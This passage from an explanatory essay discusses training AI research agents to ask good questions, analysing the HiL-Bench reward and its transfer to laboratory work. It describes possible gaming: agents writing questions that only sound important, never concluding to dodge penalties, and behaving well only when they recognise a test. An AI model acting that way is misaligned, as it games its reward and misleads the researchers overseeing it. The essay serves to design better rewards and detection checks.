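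The reward also sets its own threshold for asking. A question with probability *r* of targeting a new blocker has an average reward of 0.3*r* − 0.1(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is above 25%. In a task with four blockers, finding one also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the threshold to about 15%.

This reward happens to suit a laboratory where a question takes 1.5 hours and a missed blocker wastes 10 hours. If a missed blocker wasted 3 hours, the agent should ask only when *r* is above 50%, and a model trained with this reward would ask far too many questions.

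### What could go wrong in a laboratory

The HiL-Bench reward scores an agent's questions but not whether it solves the task. An agent trained on it for long enough might ask about things it could look up, or ask good questions and neglect the task. HiL-Bench limits the first problem because the answers aren't in the files, but in a laboratory many of them are in a notebook. Nobody has a complete list of the real blockers in a research project either, so a person or another model would have to judge each question, and the agent could learn to write questions that only sound important.

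A reward based on total losses, as in the proposed test, would be harder to exploit. It could subtract a point for each hour lost to questions, wasted steps and wrong conclusions. A question would then raise the reward only if it saved more time than it took. The reward also needs a penalty for reporting that no conclusion is possible when the data do support one, or the agent could avoid every penalty by never concluding anything. However, it is hard to tell which questions helped from a single score at the end of a long investigation. A developer might therefore reward individual questions early in training and switch to total losses later.

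To avoid needless questions, an agent needs to train on tasks with nothing wrong in them, in the proportion found in real work. If half of the odd-looking sample sheets in training contain a real error, the agent may learn to ask about every one, and keep doing so in a laboratory where hardly any of them contain errors.

An agent might also learn to ask only when it recognises a test, and to keep guessing in real projects. It could recognise training tasks by features that real projects lack, such as a simulated human who replies instantly and always knows the answer. None of the experiments above checked for this behaviour. Developers could make it less likely by varying the tools and delaying some of the replies. A laboratory could check for it by planting a few known flaws in ordinary projects and comparing how often the agent raises them there and in an undisguised test.

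Even without gaming, the training may not carry over to a new field. In HiL-Bench, less than half of the improvement in Ask-F1 transferred between databases and software, and making a new material probably differs more from both than they differ from each other. The laboratory should therefore measure a trained agent's calibration again on the kind of work the laboratory does.

Training can also pass on the grader's mistakes. An agent that earns points for accurate confidence learns to estimate how likely the grader is to mark its answer right. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors may distort a model's confidence. If a grader accepted disordered oxides from the 1980s as new materials, a perfectly trained agent would be very confident that they were new. The training tasks should therefore include results that experts later overturned, with the corrected answers.

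### Training on research tasks

These teams trained their models mainly on mathematics, Wikipedia questions, records of human choices, databases and software, and none trained on scientific investigations. The science questions in their tests resemble exam questions, each with one answer and no experiment to run.

Research tasks are much harder to supply in large numbers than questions with known answers. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 such questions and He and colleagues used 30,000, while few laboratories have even a few hundred finished projects. The HiL-Bench experiment is more encouraging because it needed only 120 tasks of each kind, although each task went through five or six rounds of human review.

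Several laboratories could pool their finished projects and plant flaws in some of them, as in the test proposed earlier. They would have to keep the training projects separate from the test projects. Preferably, they would also reserve some types of flaw for the test, because an agent trained on mislabelled samples may do well on new ones and still miss a retracted source.
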